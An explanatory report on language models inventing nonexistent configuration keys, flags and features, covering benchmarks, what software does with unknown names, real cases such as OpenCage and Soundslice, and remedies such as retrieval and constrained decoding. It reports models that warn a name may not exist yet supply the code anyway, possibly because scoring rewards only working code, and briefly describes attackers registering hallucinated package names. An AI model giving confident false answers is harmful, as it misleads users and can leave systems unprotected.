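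Dasu and colleagues suggest that models do best in the programming languages that appear most often in their training data, but that does not explain the result for npm, because JavaScript is one of the most common languages on the web. The size of the registry may matter more. npm has millions of packages, so an unfamiliar name is no reason for suspicion. Java's standard library is much smaller, so an unfamiliar name such as `java.util.concurrent.ConstantTimeMap` is more suspicious. But a compiler's flags are also a limited set, and models accepted most of the false ones, so size can't be the whole explanation either.

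More capable models were much better at rejecting requests that contradicted well-known theory, such as those based on a security myth or asking for a guarantee that no machine-learning system can offer. In the first version, the four best models accepted 23% of these requests and the four worst accepted 82%. The gap was smaller for fictional npm packages, Rust packages and system integrations, where the four best accepted 87% of requests and the four worst 98%. In the current version, a model with 671 billion weights accepted every fictional npm and Rust package. Only MiniMax-M3 resisted plausible false names, and it also failed to give any answer more often than any other model, even to requests it could have fulfilled.

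All of these were open models. The results might not hold for the strongest commercial ones, which the study did not test.

In the first version, 20% of the bad answers included a warning that the name might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still supplied the code. The share was 4% for the two oldest models and 43% for the three best. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models learn to detect impossible requests before they learn to refuse them.

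The right remedy depends on whether the model is uncertain about the name. If it isn't, it needs information about the software. But a model that writes "this flag may not exist" above a command containing the flag already has some of that information and needs to act on it. Scoring may explain why it includes the command anyway, since a test that rewards only working code gives no credit for an answer that stops at the warning.

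The benchmark mostly gives the model a false name or an impossible goal. Many support questions assume only that a feature exists, as in "Which setting makes this database read-only?", so the model must come up with the name itself. The invented options that Li and colleagues found while building KaliBench may have had a similar cause. Testing models on ordinary support questions about missing features would show how often they invent names this way.

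### Formats that leave no room for doubt

The format of the answer could also encourage invention. An assistant writing a paragraph can say "I don't think this program has a read-only setting", but a configuration file consists of names and values and has no obvious place for that sentence. If the format does have this effect, models should invent more names when users ask for a finished file than when they ask for an explanation.

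Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested a similar idea with questions that nobody could answer. One set of 40 social media posts came with the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and the models had to describe how people had reacted. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a JSON form with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in a JSON form with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often the models made up a reaction:

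| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 1 of 40 attempts when it could write freely, and in all 40 when it had to fill in the form. On 20 customer support tickets whose phone calls had not been transcribed, its rate of making things up rose from 0% in prose to 100% with required fields.

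The effect of the format depends heavily on the model, and results from the other models support the idea much less. Eight of the nine open models already made up a reaction at least 82% of the time in prose, which left little room for the form to make them worse. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with a form. Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill in the strict form, and Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 attempts. When they refused, both wrote an explanation instead, which is honest but would break a program that expected JSON.

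GPT-5.5's answers about the support tickets show which form fields lead it to invent information. It invented a mood all 20 times when a field asked for the customer's mood and accepted only a fixed set of values. Another field asked for a quotation from the customer and accepted any text. GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation there, and instead wrote that none was available.

Telling the model not to guess did not always help. Usman added an instruction not to infer people's feelings and to point out missing evidence. This cut invention from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task, but with required fields it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5.

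A configuration file is usually less restrictive than Usman's strict form. The model can leave out an optional setting, and Terraform, YAML and shell scripts all allow comments, so it can write `# no read-only option found` next to the code. Standard JSON does not allow comments, so it is closer to the strict form. The experiment also measured invented opinions, not invented names, and was run by one independent researcher using artificial examples.

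Other research confirms that format can change an answer, but doesn't show that it leads to invented names. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to choose one item from a category, such as a colour. Requesting the reply in JSON changed 53% of the answers a model consistently gave in chat, mostly to ones that other models also favoured. For example, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in chat but always chose it in JSON. Every colour was a valid answer, so the study could not measure errors. If the same shift affects software names, a request for JSON might push models towards the most conventional name, which would reduce errors when the software follows convention but increase them otherwise.

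A strict format may also take up capacity the model would otherwise use for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of difficult mathematics problems when it could write freely, and 34% when the prompt required JSON that followed a long schema. It solved 51% in a mode that required valid JSON but no particular schema, a drop small enough to be due to chance. These results come from old models and mathematics problems, but a model with less room to reason might also have less chance to check a name before writing it.

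The claim that configuration formats themselves cause invention is still a hypothesis. A direct test could use 200 support questions about programs with complete schemas. Half would ask for something the program can do and half for a feature it lacks. Each model would answer every question in four formats:

- an explanation in prose
- a configuration file that allows comments
- JSON alone
- JSON with an extra field, `unsupported`, for requests the software cannot meet

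Every prompt would ask for the exact name of the setting, if one exists, so that a vague answer in prose would not count as a success. The researchers would then look up each name in the schema and count the answers with at least one invented name.

If the answer format matters, models should invent names more often in JSON than in prose on the 100 questions about missing features, and less often once they have the `unsupported` field. The other 100 questions would show whether a model avoids mistakes by calling everything unsupported. A test of this size could detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but probably not a rise of five percentage points. If the rates were about the same in all four formats, the false assumption in the question would explain the invented names better than the answer format would.

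## What happens when an administrator uses an invented setting?

When software does not recognise a name, it usually rejects the file or command, ignores the name, or reads it as something else. The outcome depends more on the software than on the assistant, so the same mistake can waste a minute of an administrator's time with one program and lock them out of a server with another.

### When the software rejects the name

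An invented setting usually does the least harm when the software rejects it, because the administrator sees the error right away. Terraform checks argument names before it creates anything, so an invented argument leaves existing servers and networks unchanged.

That check misses invented database settings, so any error comes from Amazon after Terraform has started making changes. Terraform does not undo the changes it has already made, which can leave the administrator with a half-finished update.

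A rejected file does more damage when it belongs to a program the administrator depends on. Most administrators manage distant Linux servers over SSH, an encrypted connection to the server's command line. The program that accepts these connections, `sshd`, reads its settings from a file when it starts. The source code in OpenBSD's *servconf.c* shows that `sshd` goes through the file line by line and counts the lines it cannot use. If there is even one, it stops with a message like this:

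```
/etc/ssh/sshd_config: terminating, 1 bad configuration options
```

A single invented setting can keep `sshd`, the SSH server, from starting. If SSH is the only way into the machine, the administrator cannot log in again to remove the setting. Ubuntu's *OpenSSH server*, a guide for administrators, warns of this and recommends running `sudo sshd -t` to check the configuration file before restarting `sshd`. A session that is already open usually survives the restart, so the administrator can still fix the file from there. If they have already closed that session, they may need the hosting company's emergency console.

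`sshd` tolerates some outdated setting names. Its developers keep a list of retired settings, and when one appears in the configuration file, `sshd` logs it and goes on to the next line. `UsePrivilegeSeparation`, a security setting that many old guides recommend, is on that list because `sshd` now always does what the setting used to switch on. Following that old advice leaves the server running, but an invented setting would stop it.

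The web server nginx rejects a configuration file that contains an unknown setting, and the damage depends on how the administrator applies the change. If the administrator reloads the configuration, nginx keeps running with the old settings and the website stays up. If the administrator restarts nginx, the old process stops, the new one fails to start, and the website goes down.

An error also helps only if something stops when it occurs. Suppose an assistant writes this backup script, in which `--compress-level` is an invented flag:

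```
tar --create --compress-level=9 --file=/backup/new.tar /data
rm /backup/old.tar
```

`tar`, which packs files into an archive, rejects the flag and creates no backup. By default, the shell still runs the second line, which deletes the old backup. An administrator watching the screen sees the error, but a script like this often runs at night, and the message ends up in a log that people may not read.

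### When the software ignores the name

Some programs ignore a setting they don't recognize and give little sign of the problem. One is systemd, which starts and supervises background programs on most Linux systems and reads each program's settings from a "unit file". According to its manual, if a unit file contains an unknown option, systemd writes a warning to the log and loads the rest of the file.

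Suppose an administrator wants to use systemd to cut a program off from the network. The real option is `PrivateNetwork=yes`, but an assistant writes `ProtectNetwork=yes`, which sounds just as plausible because many of systemd's security options begin with `Protect`. The program starts normally and keeps its network access. The line stays in the configuration file and could take effect if a later version of systemd added an option with that name.

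systemd doesn't even give a warning if the unknown name begins with `X-`, because it reserves such names for other programs to store their own information in unit files.

The JavaScript function `fetch`, which requests data from a web address, gives no warning for any unknown option. In this line, a programmer wants to give up after five seconds:

```
fetch("https://example.com/report", { timeout: 5000 })
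```

`fetch` has no `timeout` option, so a request that sets one can run for much longer than intended. Axios, another JavaScript tool for web requests, does have a `timeout` option, which may be why it seems natural here. The programmer will probably not notice the problem until a server responds slowly.

In Kubernetes, the outcome depends on how the request reaches the server. The Kubernetes API documentation describes three modes for handling unknown names. The table shows what each mode does with a file that contains `replica: 3` instead of `replicas: 3`, the setting for running three copies of a program. Without a valid `replicas` line, Kubernetes runs one copy.

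| Mode | What the server does | Who uses it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Rejects the request and lists the unknown names | `kubectl` |
| Warn | Drops the line, runs one copy and returns a warning | The server itself |
| Ignore | Drops the line, runs one copy and gives no sign of it | Nobody (the request must ask for it) |

An administrator who uses `kubectl` to apply a Kubernetes file with an invented setting gets an error. A script that sends the same file directly to the server gets a success message, with a warning in the reply's headers that many scripts never print. Controllers, the programs that change a cluster automatically, also use this mode, called Warn, by default (Kubernetes, 2023).

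Even Strict mode may not reveal an invented name on the first attempt. If the file also has a more basic error, such as text in a field that requires a number, the Kubernetes server reports only that error. The administrator learns about the unknown name after fixing the first error and trying again.

An organisation can define its own kinds of object in Kubernetes and set them to keep unrecognised fields. If it does, an administrator who later looks up one of these objects will find the invented setting stored there, which looks like proof that the setting works even if no program reads it.

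There are good reasons for this leniency. *KEP-2885* (2021), the Kubernetes design proposal for the three modes, made strict checking optional on the server so that existing programs would keep working. Early tests also found that checking for unknown names made requests about 20% slower and used 25% to 30% more memory, although later tests found almost no slowdown for most requests.

`kubectl` used to check files itself, using descriptions that lacked some real fields, so the developers kept the checks loose to avoid rejecting valid files, a problem that also affected the help-text checker discussed earlier. Because `fetch` ignores unknown options, a website can use a new option without breaking in older browsers.

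### When the software reads the name as something else

Many command-line programs accept a shortened flag if only one real flag begins that way. Suppose a user wants `wget` to download a file without first checking whether a copy is already on the disk, and an assistant invents the flag `--no-check`. In the classic version of `wget`, only `--no-check-certificate` begins with those letters, so the program treats the invented flag as that one and doesn't check the server's identity. The download works without an error, but an attacker could have supplied the file.

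Python's standard tool for reading flags also accepts shortened names unless the programmer turns this off, so many in-house scripts do too. If a script has a flag called `--delete-source`, running it with an assistant's guess of `--delete` will trigger that flag.

A program can also misread a long name after a single dash, because it may treat each letter as a separate flag. The command `curl --insecure` skips the certificate check, but `curl -insecure`, with one dash, means something very different:

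| Part of `-insecure` | What `curl` does |
|---|---|
| `-i` | Prints the headers of the server's reply |
| `-n` | Looks for a saved user name and password for that server |
| `-s` | Hides progress and error messages |
| `-e cure` | Tells the server that the user came from a page called "cure" |

None of these options turns off the certificate check, so `curl` still refuses to connect to a server with a self-signed certificate. The `-s` option also hides the error message that would have explained why, so the user sees nothing.

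Current models rarely make this mistake with a tool as familiar as `curl`, but Li and colleagues found in KaliBench that models mix up the long and short forms of flags for less familiar tools.

Checking against a list of valid flags would not necessarily catch these errors. A checker that splits `-insecure` into letters will find that each letter is a valid flag. A checker that requires an exact match will correctly report that `--no-check` is not on the list, but an administrator who tries the command will see it work and may conclude that the checker was wrong.

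### A read-only option that did nothing

The SWI-Prolog case at the start of this account is the clearest documented example of an ignored name. Wielemaker's (2009) source code shows what the line `db_attach('example.pl', [access(readonly)])` did.

`db_attach` reads only one option, `sync`, which controls how soon the program writes changes to the file. The model's line did not include `sync`, so `db_attach` used the default, `flush`, which writes each change immediately. It ignored `access`. If the program later added a fact to the database, the library would open the file for writing and save the fact at once.

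In the current source code, opening the database can change the file. If the last entry is incomplete, perhaps because the disk was full, the library cuts it off and prints a warning. Someone who asked for read-only access to inspect a damaged file would lose that incomplete entry.

A wrong value would have been easier to spot than a wrong name. `sync` accepts only `close`, `flush` or `none`, so `sync(readonly)` would have caused an error. SWI-Prolog's manual page *A.23 library(predicate_options)* confirms that the system deliberately checks the values of options it supports and silently ignores options it doesn't. Kubernetes and `fetch` can also let an unknown name through, although Kubernetes always rejects text in a field that should hold a number and `fetch` rejects an invalid value for its `mode` option.

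SWI-Prolog's developers chose to have functions ignore unfamiliar options so that one function can pass a single list of options to several others. Each uses the options it understands. If every function rejected unfamiliar options, the programmer would have to separate the options for each one first. Ignoring unfamiliar options also means that mistyped ones disappear silently, according to the manual. The explanation was still in the manual's source for version 9.0.4 (*predopts.txt*).

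In *LLM generated code with hallucinated predicate options*, failing tests led the user to the problem. The model had also written the tests, and the user was trying to make them run every line of the program, which is unusually thorough. The user thought the false option would probably have taken longer to find without that goal. The post mentions no lost or damaged data.

The source code in *rdf persistency* shows that `rdf_attach_db`, a function in another SWI-Prolog library, accepts `access(read_only)`. The model may have carried this option over to `db_attach` and dropped the underscore. In that case, `access` is strictly a real option name used with the wrong function and a wrong value, rather than an invented name. This matters for counting errors but made no difference to the user, because `db_attach` would have ignored the correctly spelled version too.

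SWI-Prolog has a separate command that checks a program's options against the declared ones. The options for `db_attach` are declared, so the command should flag `access`, but only if someone runs it. Many other functions have lacked declarations, and in *Option preference (first or last)?* a developer describes using the coding tool Claude Code to add them.

### Why an ignored setting can cost more than an error

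Simon Willison, who writes about using language models for programming, argues that invented names are the least harmful kind of hallucination because the code fails as soon as someone runs it. He considers mistakes that the compiler or interpreter does not catch more dangerous.

This argument works well for functions. If the model had invented a function called `db_attach_readonly`, Prolog would have reported an error the first time the program called it. But an invented option can be the kind of mistake that worries Willison, because the surrounding function is real and the code runs. The argument also assumes that people run the code somewhere safe before they rely on it. An administrator who tries a setting on a live server may not discover the mistake until users notice it.

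How quickly an administrator notices that the software ignored a setting depends on what the setting was for. If it was supposed to make a website faster, the site stays slow and the administrator keeps looking for a solution. When the setting was meant to block intruders or keep backups, the server looks normal until someone breaks in or needs to recover a file.

An invented setting can waste more time if the software ignores it than if the software rejects it. Suppose an administrator asks for a setting that keeps daily backups, and the assistant invents one. If the software rejects it, the administrator loses 10 minutes finding the right name. If the software ignores it, the administrator loses no time that day, but the software makes no backups. Suppose the company has a 2% chance each year of losing its data and would need 200 hours to recreate it without a backup. The average loss is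 then 0.02 × 200, or four hours, every year until someone notices. Each year's loss is 24 times the 10 minutes lost when the software rejects the setting.

The false line can also mislead people who read the file. A colleague who sees `access(readonly)` may let more people use the program, believing they can't damage the database. An auditor may tick off "read-only access" on a checklist. Without the line, someone might have asked how the database was protected.

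In Kubernetes, the real setting `runAsNonRoot: true` prevents a program from running with full administrative rights inside its container, the closed environment that Kubernetes gives it. If an assistant instead writes the invented setting `disallowRoot: true` in a configuration file, and a script sends that file to the server in Warn mode, Kubernetes drops the line and the program may run with those rights. The administrator's copy of the file still contains the line, so anyone who reads only that copy will think the restriction is in force.

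A rejected setting can still do more harm than an ignored one. A rejected line in the `sshd` settings can lock an administrator out of a server within seconds, while an ignored line meant to change a welcome message does no harm. The most harmful cases are probably those where the setting is meant to protect something important and nobody tests that protection.

### What invented features have cost so far

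The best-documented consequences come from two companies whose customers believed ChatGPT when it described features that did not exist. Neither case involves a configuration key or flag, but both show what happens when many people follow the same false instructions.

OpenCage is a German company that sells an API for converting addresses into map coordinates and back. Within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, some new customers began saying they had heard of it from ChatGPT. Many of them made only a few requests during their free trial, then stopped. When the company asked why, a few replied that the service "didn't work".

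OpenCage found that most of these customers wanted to locate a mobile phone from its number. ChatGPT had told them that the company's API could do this and had given them Python code to copy. The company had never offered this service and had no technical way to provide it. It was soon getting support requests every day. Its co-founder Ed Freyfogle, whom The Decoder identifies as the author, wrote the post partly so that he could send these customers to it.

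Freyfogle blamed YouTube tutorials that made the same false claim and that ChatGPT had presumably learned from. The videos had brought in only a handful of disappointed customers. He described the problem with ChatGPT as "several orders of magnitude bigger" but gave no figures, so he may not have meant the phrase literally.

The second company, Soundslice, runs a website for practising music. One of its features turns photographs of sheet music into notation that the site can play. In 2025, the developer Adrian Holovaty noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way to write guitar music with keyboard characters. The site could not read this format. Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, then tried ChatGPT and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it.

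In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) explains that Soundslice decided to build the missing feature. He was glad to help users but uneasy about letting false information determine what the company built.

Holovaty later said that the site received about 5 to 10 of these images a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in total, according to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*. The company expected to add the feature in only a few hours. According to Slashdot's *Soundslice Adds ASCII Tab Support After ChatGPT Hallucinates Feature*, Holovaty thought the main harm was to the company's reputation, because new users arrived expecting something the site could not do.

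Few vendors can solve the problem by adding the invented feature. Soundslice needed only a small feature that suited its product, whereas OpenCage could not have built a phone locator. The developers of a program like `sshd` would have to test and maintain any new setting for years, and administrators with older versions would still get an error. If an assistant invents a security setting, accepting its name without providing the protection would make the problem worse.

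These two cases also came to light because both companies run online services. Soundslice could see the failed uploads in its error logs, and OpenCage could see that customers were leaving and could ask them why. When a program runs on an administrator's own machine, its developers usually learn that it rejected or ignored an invented name only if the administrator contacts them, perhaps to report that an option "doesn't work". If the administrator doesn't mention that the option came from an assistant, a maintainer can spend time searching old versions for a feature that never existed. No one seems to have counted such reports.

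No well-documented outage appears to have an invented setting as its confirmed cause. Such outages may have happened without being identified, because a company that reports a "configuration error" may not know or say whether an AI wrote the faulty line.

The studies of administrators' work do not give the time lost either. The trade-fair study's count of failed commands, for example, does not show how long the engineers spent on them. Surveys that ask developers how much time they spend correcting AI-written code provide only indirect evidence, because they do not separate time spent on non-existent flags from time spent on faulty logic, and most of the people surveyed write software rather than administer servers.

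### Can an attacker claim an invented name?

*Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that models tend to invent the same package names repeatedly. Attackers can therefore register invented package or repository names and wait for someone to install the contents. Researchers have used this technique to run their own code through popular AI assistants (Kovacs, 2026, *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*).

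An attacker usually cannot do the same with a configuration key, because a program reading a configuration file looks for names already in its own code, not names in a public registry. To make `access(readonly)` do something harmful in `db_attach`, an attacker would have to change SWI-Prolog itself, either on the user's machine or in an official release, and anyone able to do that could cause harm without an invented option.

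The exceptions are settings whose value is the name of something to download. For example, a Terraform file can specify a provider, which Terraform then downloads from a public registry. If an assistant invents the provider, an attacker might be able to publish one under that name and run code on the administrator's machine.

An attacker could also benefit from an ignored setting without claiming its name. If assistants often recommend the same non-existent security setting for a program, many servers running that program are probably unprotected, and their administrators are unlikely to be looking for the problem.

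### What an incident log would need to record

All the direct evidence of harm is anecdotal. It consists of one forum post and two companies' accounts, all written or supplied by the people affected. They had little reason to make the stories up, and the source code confirms the central claim in the Prolog case. But people are more likely to publish a strange or amusing story than an ordinary one, so these cases can't show how common such incidents are or how much harm a typical one does.

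The three accounts also leave out much of what a researcher would want to know:

| | SWI-Prolog user | OpenCage | Soundslice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name or feature | `access(readonly)` | Locating a phone by its number | Importing ASCII tablature |
| Assistant | Not named | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Model version | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| How someone found the problem | Failing tests | Asking customers who left | Error logs |
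| Scale | One program | Support requests every day | About 5–10 images a day |
| Users' lost time | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, includes Holovaty's post. The database makes such posts easier to find but does not supply the missing details. To measure the problem, a company would have to record those details when an incident happens.

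The log should contain the question, the full answer, the model's version and whether the model could search the web. It should also include the exact line the administrator used and the software version, so that somebody can later work out whether the name was invented, stale or misplaced.

To measure the harm, the log has to record what the software did with the invented name and when. It should include when the administrator applied the setting, when someone noticed the problem, and when the administrator fixed it. The gap between the first two is how long the company unknowingly went without the protection or feature it wanted, and the gap between the last two is how long the repair took. The first gap may be a few seconds if the software returns an error message, but it could be years if the software ignores a backup setting. The log should also record the hours of work lost, downtime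 and damage to data, even when these are zero.

Even an accurate log would leave out ignored settings that nobody has noticed yet. A company could estimate their number by taking a random sample of the files that administrators wrote with an assistant's help and looking up every name in them. Suppose the company has 5,000 such files and finds ignored names in 4 of the 200 it samples. That rate of 2% suggests about 100 affected files overall. With only four cases, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

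The company would also need to record how often administrators used the assistants' answers successfully. Ten incidents in a month would be alarming if administrators had followed 50 answers, but much less so if they had followed 50,000. To work out how much time the assistants save or waste overall, the company would have to compare the lost time with the time administrators spend on similar tasks without an assistant, since people also misread manuals and copy outdated settings from forums.

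## How much does it help to give the model the documentation or the schema?

Giving a small model the right page of documentation can more than double the share of valid calls it writes, but the wrong page can make a strong model do worse than it would with no page. A schema can also be used to restrict the answer to the names it contains, although the model may then pick a real name that does the wrong thing. Nearly all the evidence comes from generated code and configuration files, and much of it from models released in 2024.

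### How retrieval works

In retrieval, a program first splits the documentation into short passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a question arrives, the program searches the index and copies the best-matching passages into the prompt before the model answers.

A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A semantic search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

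A prompt can contain many words, such as file and variable names, that are unrelated to the function the model needs. Jain and colleagues therefore base the search on the model's own guess. The model first answers without documentation, a keyword search looks for functions that resemble that answer, and the model answers again with their documentation at the top of the prompt. In one CloudAPIBench task, the model first wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The two names share "get" and "upgrade", so even an invented name can lead the search to the right page.

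### Which part of the documentation helps

To find out what a model needs from a page, Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, different parts of the right function's documentation:

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function's name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
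| Name, description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full page | 685 | 88.75% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the list of arguments. Adding a description of what the function does to its name barely helped. The full documentation page gave a further gain of two percentage points over the argument list but used 13 times as many tokens.

For a configuration file, the equivalent of the argument list is the set of names a block accepts, which a program can take from the schema. A help article that explains what a setting is for but doesn't give its exact spelling would probably help much less.

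These figures are close to the best that retrieval could achieve with this model, because the search always found the right function. Even with the full page, 11% of the calls were invalid.

### When the search finds the wrong page

Real searches sometimes fail, so Jain and colleagues also built a search tool whose accuracy they could set. When it found the right page half the time, the share of StarCoder2-3B's calls that were valid rose from 11.61% to 46.07% for rare functions but fell from 84.39% to 67.32% for common ones. The tool had to find the right page more than 80% of the time to avoid lowering the share for common functions.

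The drop was larger for GPT-4o, whose valid calls for common functions fell from 93.66% to 54.63%. If it got about 95% of them right when it had the right page, it must have got only about 14% right when it had the wrong one. GPT-4o was instructed to use the supplied information as a reference, and it may have followed that instruction too closely by calling whichever function the page described. Such a call fails the test but contains no invented name, so part of the drop may come from calls to real functions that were wrong for the task.

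The test's instructions also allowed GPT-4o to answer only with a single call, so it could not point out that a page was irrelevant. An assistant that can detect an irrelevant page and search again should do better.

A remedy that uses fewer resources is to retrieve documentation only when the model seems to need it. Jain and colleagues used two signals to decide this. They looked up the function's name in a reference list and retrieved documentation if the name was missing. They also retrieved it if the model's confidence was below 0.8, defining confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the name. For example, a name whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 would have a confidence of 0.60 and trigger retrieval.

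The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls with the search tool that was right half the time:

| Retrieval | Common functions | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Always | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Selective | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

Selective retrieval looked up only 3.41% of the common functions but about half of the rare ones. It beat constant retrieval even for rare functions, presumably because GPT-4o could already use some of them correctly, and for those a wrong page could only make its answers worse. DeepSeekCoder-33B still lost about three points on common functions with selective retrieval.

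Both signals cover the function's name but not its parameters. A model that confidently calls a real function with an invented parameter, like the `LifecycleHookToken` described earlier, would get no documentation. An assistant that answers questions about settings would also have to check every setting name in its draft.

### Letting the model search for itself

Jouini tested retrieval on 186 Terraform tasks in July 2026. In one version, a program fetched pages before the model started writing. In two others, the model could search, read the results and search again while it worked. In the first of these, it searched an index of short passages. In the second, it requested pages from a documentation server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside tools.

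These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model:

| Documentation | Files that failed validation | Fully correct files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 26 |
| Pages fetched in advance | 98 | 61 |
| Documentation server | 82 | 79 |
| Index of short passages | 66 | 85 |

A model that runs its own searches can also look up a second resource type or the contents of a nested block if it needs them partway through a task. Searching did not slow Qwen down. It took 36 seconds per task with the index and 42 seconds with no documentation.

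The difference in fully correct files between the index and the server could be due to chance. Jouini attributes the index's lead to its short passages, because the server's long replies took up much of the 32,000 tokens that Qwen can read at once.

The documentation may not account for all of the improvement. In the run described earlier with one worked example and no documentation, Qwen produced 84 correct files, almost as many as with the index. The example showed a simple resource with a single argument and could not have taught Qwen the schemas of other resource types, so some of the original failures probably had other causes, such as badly formatted output. With the index, Qwen produced correct files for 67 tasks it had failed without the index, but it also failed 8 tasks it had previously got right.

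For GPT-4o, the documentation server raised overall success from 41.4% to 70.4% and cut validation failures from 76 to 27. The newer GPT-5.4 had 28 validation failures without documentation. Jouini did not test GPT-5.4 with the server, so it is unclear how much documentation would help a model that already gets most of the names right.

*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, October 2026) also evaluated a documentation server. Three models were asked to write programs that plan factory and warehouse work by calling a solver, which is software that searches for the best schedule. With a direct request, 14.8% of the programs ran correctly as written. With several cooperating agents and a server for the solver's documentation, 59.3% did.

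The agents in this comparison also split the work into stages, first describing the problem mathematically and then writing the code, so it does not show that the server alone caused the improvement.

No 2026 study seems to have isolated the effect of a documentation server on answers to support questions. The closest evidence is the test of programming conversations described earlier, in which web search halved the share of flagged responses for GPT-5.2 but made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.5.

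### Passages or a schema?

Documentation pages mix valid names with explanations and examples, while a schema lists only the names and rules. Nekrasov and colleagues compared the two on 457 Terraform tasks with GPT-4o.

The first method cut the provider's documentation into passages of up to 1,500 characters and added the five closest matches to the prompt. The second method ran the same search but used the passages only to identify the resource types the task involved. It then took each type's entry from a database built from the provider's schema. Each entry included the required arguments and blocks, the names of the optional arguments and an example. Later versions added more to these entries.

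| Added to the prompt | Average prompt length in tokens | Passed Terraform's checks | Also matched the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 175 | 37.2% | 27.1% |
| Five passages | 1,432 | 70.2% | 52.5% |
| Schema entries | 1,462 | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| Schema entries with the most relevant optional settings | 2,319 | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| The same, with descriptions rewritten by a model | 2,418 | 83.2% | 62.6% |
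| Schema entries with related resource types | 3,517 | 80.3% | 60.4% |

(These figures come from the paper's results tables. The abstract gives 75.3% for technical success, but in the tables that number is the share of valid files that matched the description.)

Factual errors, mostly names that Terraform did not accept, fell from 502 with no documentation to 136 with documentation passages and 61 with schema entries. The passages and the basic schema entries were about equally long, so the schema's advantage came from its content or structure, not from extra text.

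Neither method did much to prevent the other kind of failure, in which a file is valid but doesn't match the user's description. Between 72% and 76% of the files that passed Terraform's checks matched the description, whatever the prompt contained. For example, when a user asked for a serverless cluster, GPT-4o without documentation wrote `aws_msk_cluster` instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. Both are real resource types, so a list of valid names does not show which one the user needs.

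More information did not always help. The version with related resource types solved some complicated tasks that the others failed, but it also led GPT-4o to add unnecessary resources to simple ones. But the basic entries left out a necessary detail. They listed an optional block called `secondary_artifacts` without saying that using it requires `artifact_identifier`, so GPT-4o left `artifact_identifier` out.

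The search often failed to find what the model needed. In 10 failed files that Nekrasov and colleagues examined, 70% of the factual errors involved resource types that the search had not found. It would probably miss more in practice, because their database held only the 199 resource types that the benchmark uses, while the AWS provider has more than 1,000, many with similar names.

### Blocking names that are not in the schema

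A model can use an invalid option even when its prompt lists the valid ones. When Chen and colleagues gave four small models the valid function names for tasks in a private Huawei project, an average of 44% of the calls were still wrong.

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a name that is not on a list of valid names. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid name and sets the probability of all others to zero. The program can store the valid names as a tree, in which names that begin the same way share a branch.

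In the Java example described earlier, the model wrote the non-existent `getReact()` instead of `willReact()`. Suppose the valid functions are these four:

```
getCurrentActivity()
setCurrentActivity()
setReact()
willReact()
```

The first token can be `get`, `set` or `will`. If the model picks `get`, the program blocks `React`, because no valid name continues that way. This prevents the invented function, but the model can no longer write the right one either, because it doesn't start with `get`. It has to finish with `getCurrentActivity()`, a real function that does not answer the question.

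The main weakness of constrained decoding is that it checks one token at a time, and a token can be valid even if every name that starts with it is wrong for the task. A model that picks such a token has to finish with a real name that is wrong. This may be worse for the user than an invented name, because a real name will pass a lookup and the software will accept it. The same thing can happen when the software lacks the feature. If a program has no read-only option, a model that must choose from its real options will choose one that does something else, unless the list includes a way to answer "not supported".

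Chen and colleagues reduce the risk by also giving the model an outline of the surrounding project, to make it more likely to start with the right token. They tested the outline with constrained decoding on 109 tasks from Huawei's internal projects, which no public model could have memorised. With the company's own 11-billion-weight model, 85.45% of the calls were wrong when it was given only the unfinished function. Adding similar code from the project reduced this to 60.90%, and the outline with constrained decoding reduced it to 25.45%. The extra work took 0.03 seconds per call.

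Most of the remaining errors are probably not invented names. In the paper's public test, the share of wrong calls and the share with the right function name add up to about 100%, so the error rate apparently includes real functions that were wrong for the task. Constrained decoding reduced errors less than the context did. It cut the error rate by about 12 percentage points in tasks where the programmer had just started a function and the model had the full outline.

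*DocCGen* (2024) applies the idea to commands for the Bash shell and to configuration files for Ansible, a tool that sets up servers. It first searches the documentation for the right command or Ansible module, then restricts the model's output to the names and structure documented for it. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, early results suggested that small models with these restrictions could outperform larger ones without them, especially on modules absent from their training examples. If the search picks the wrong command, however, the model can use only that command's flags.

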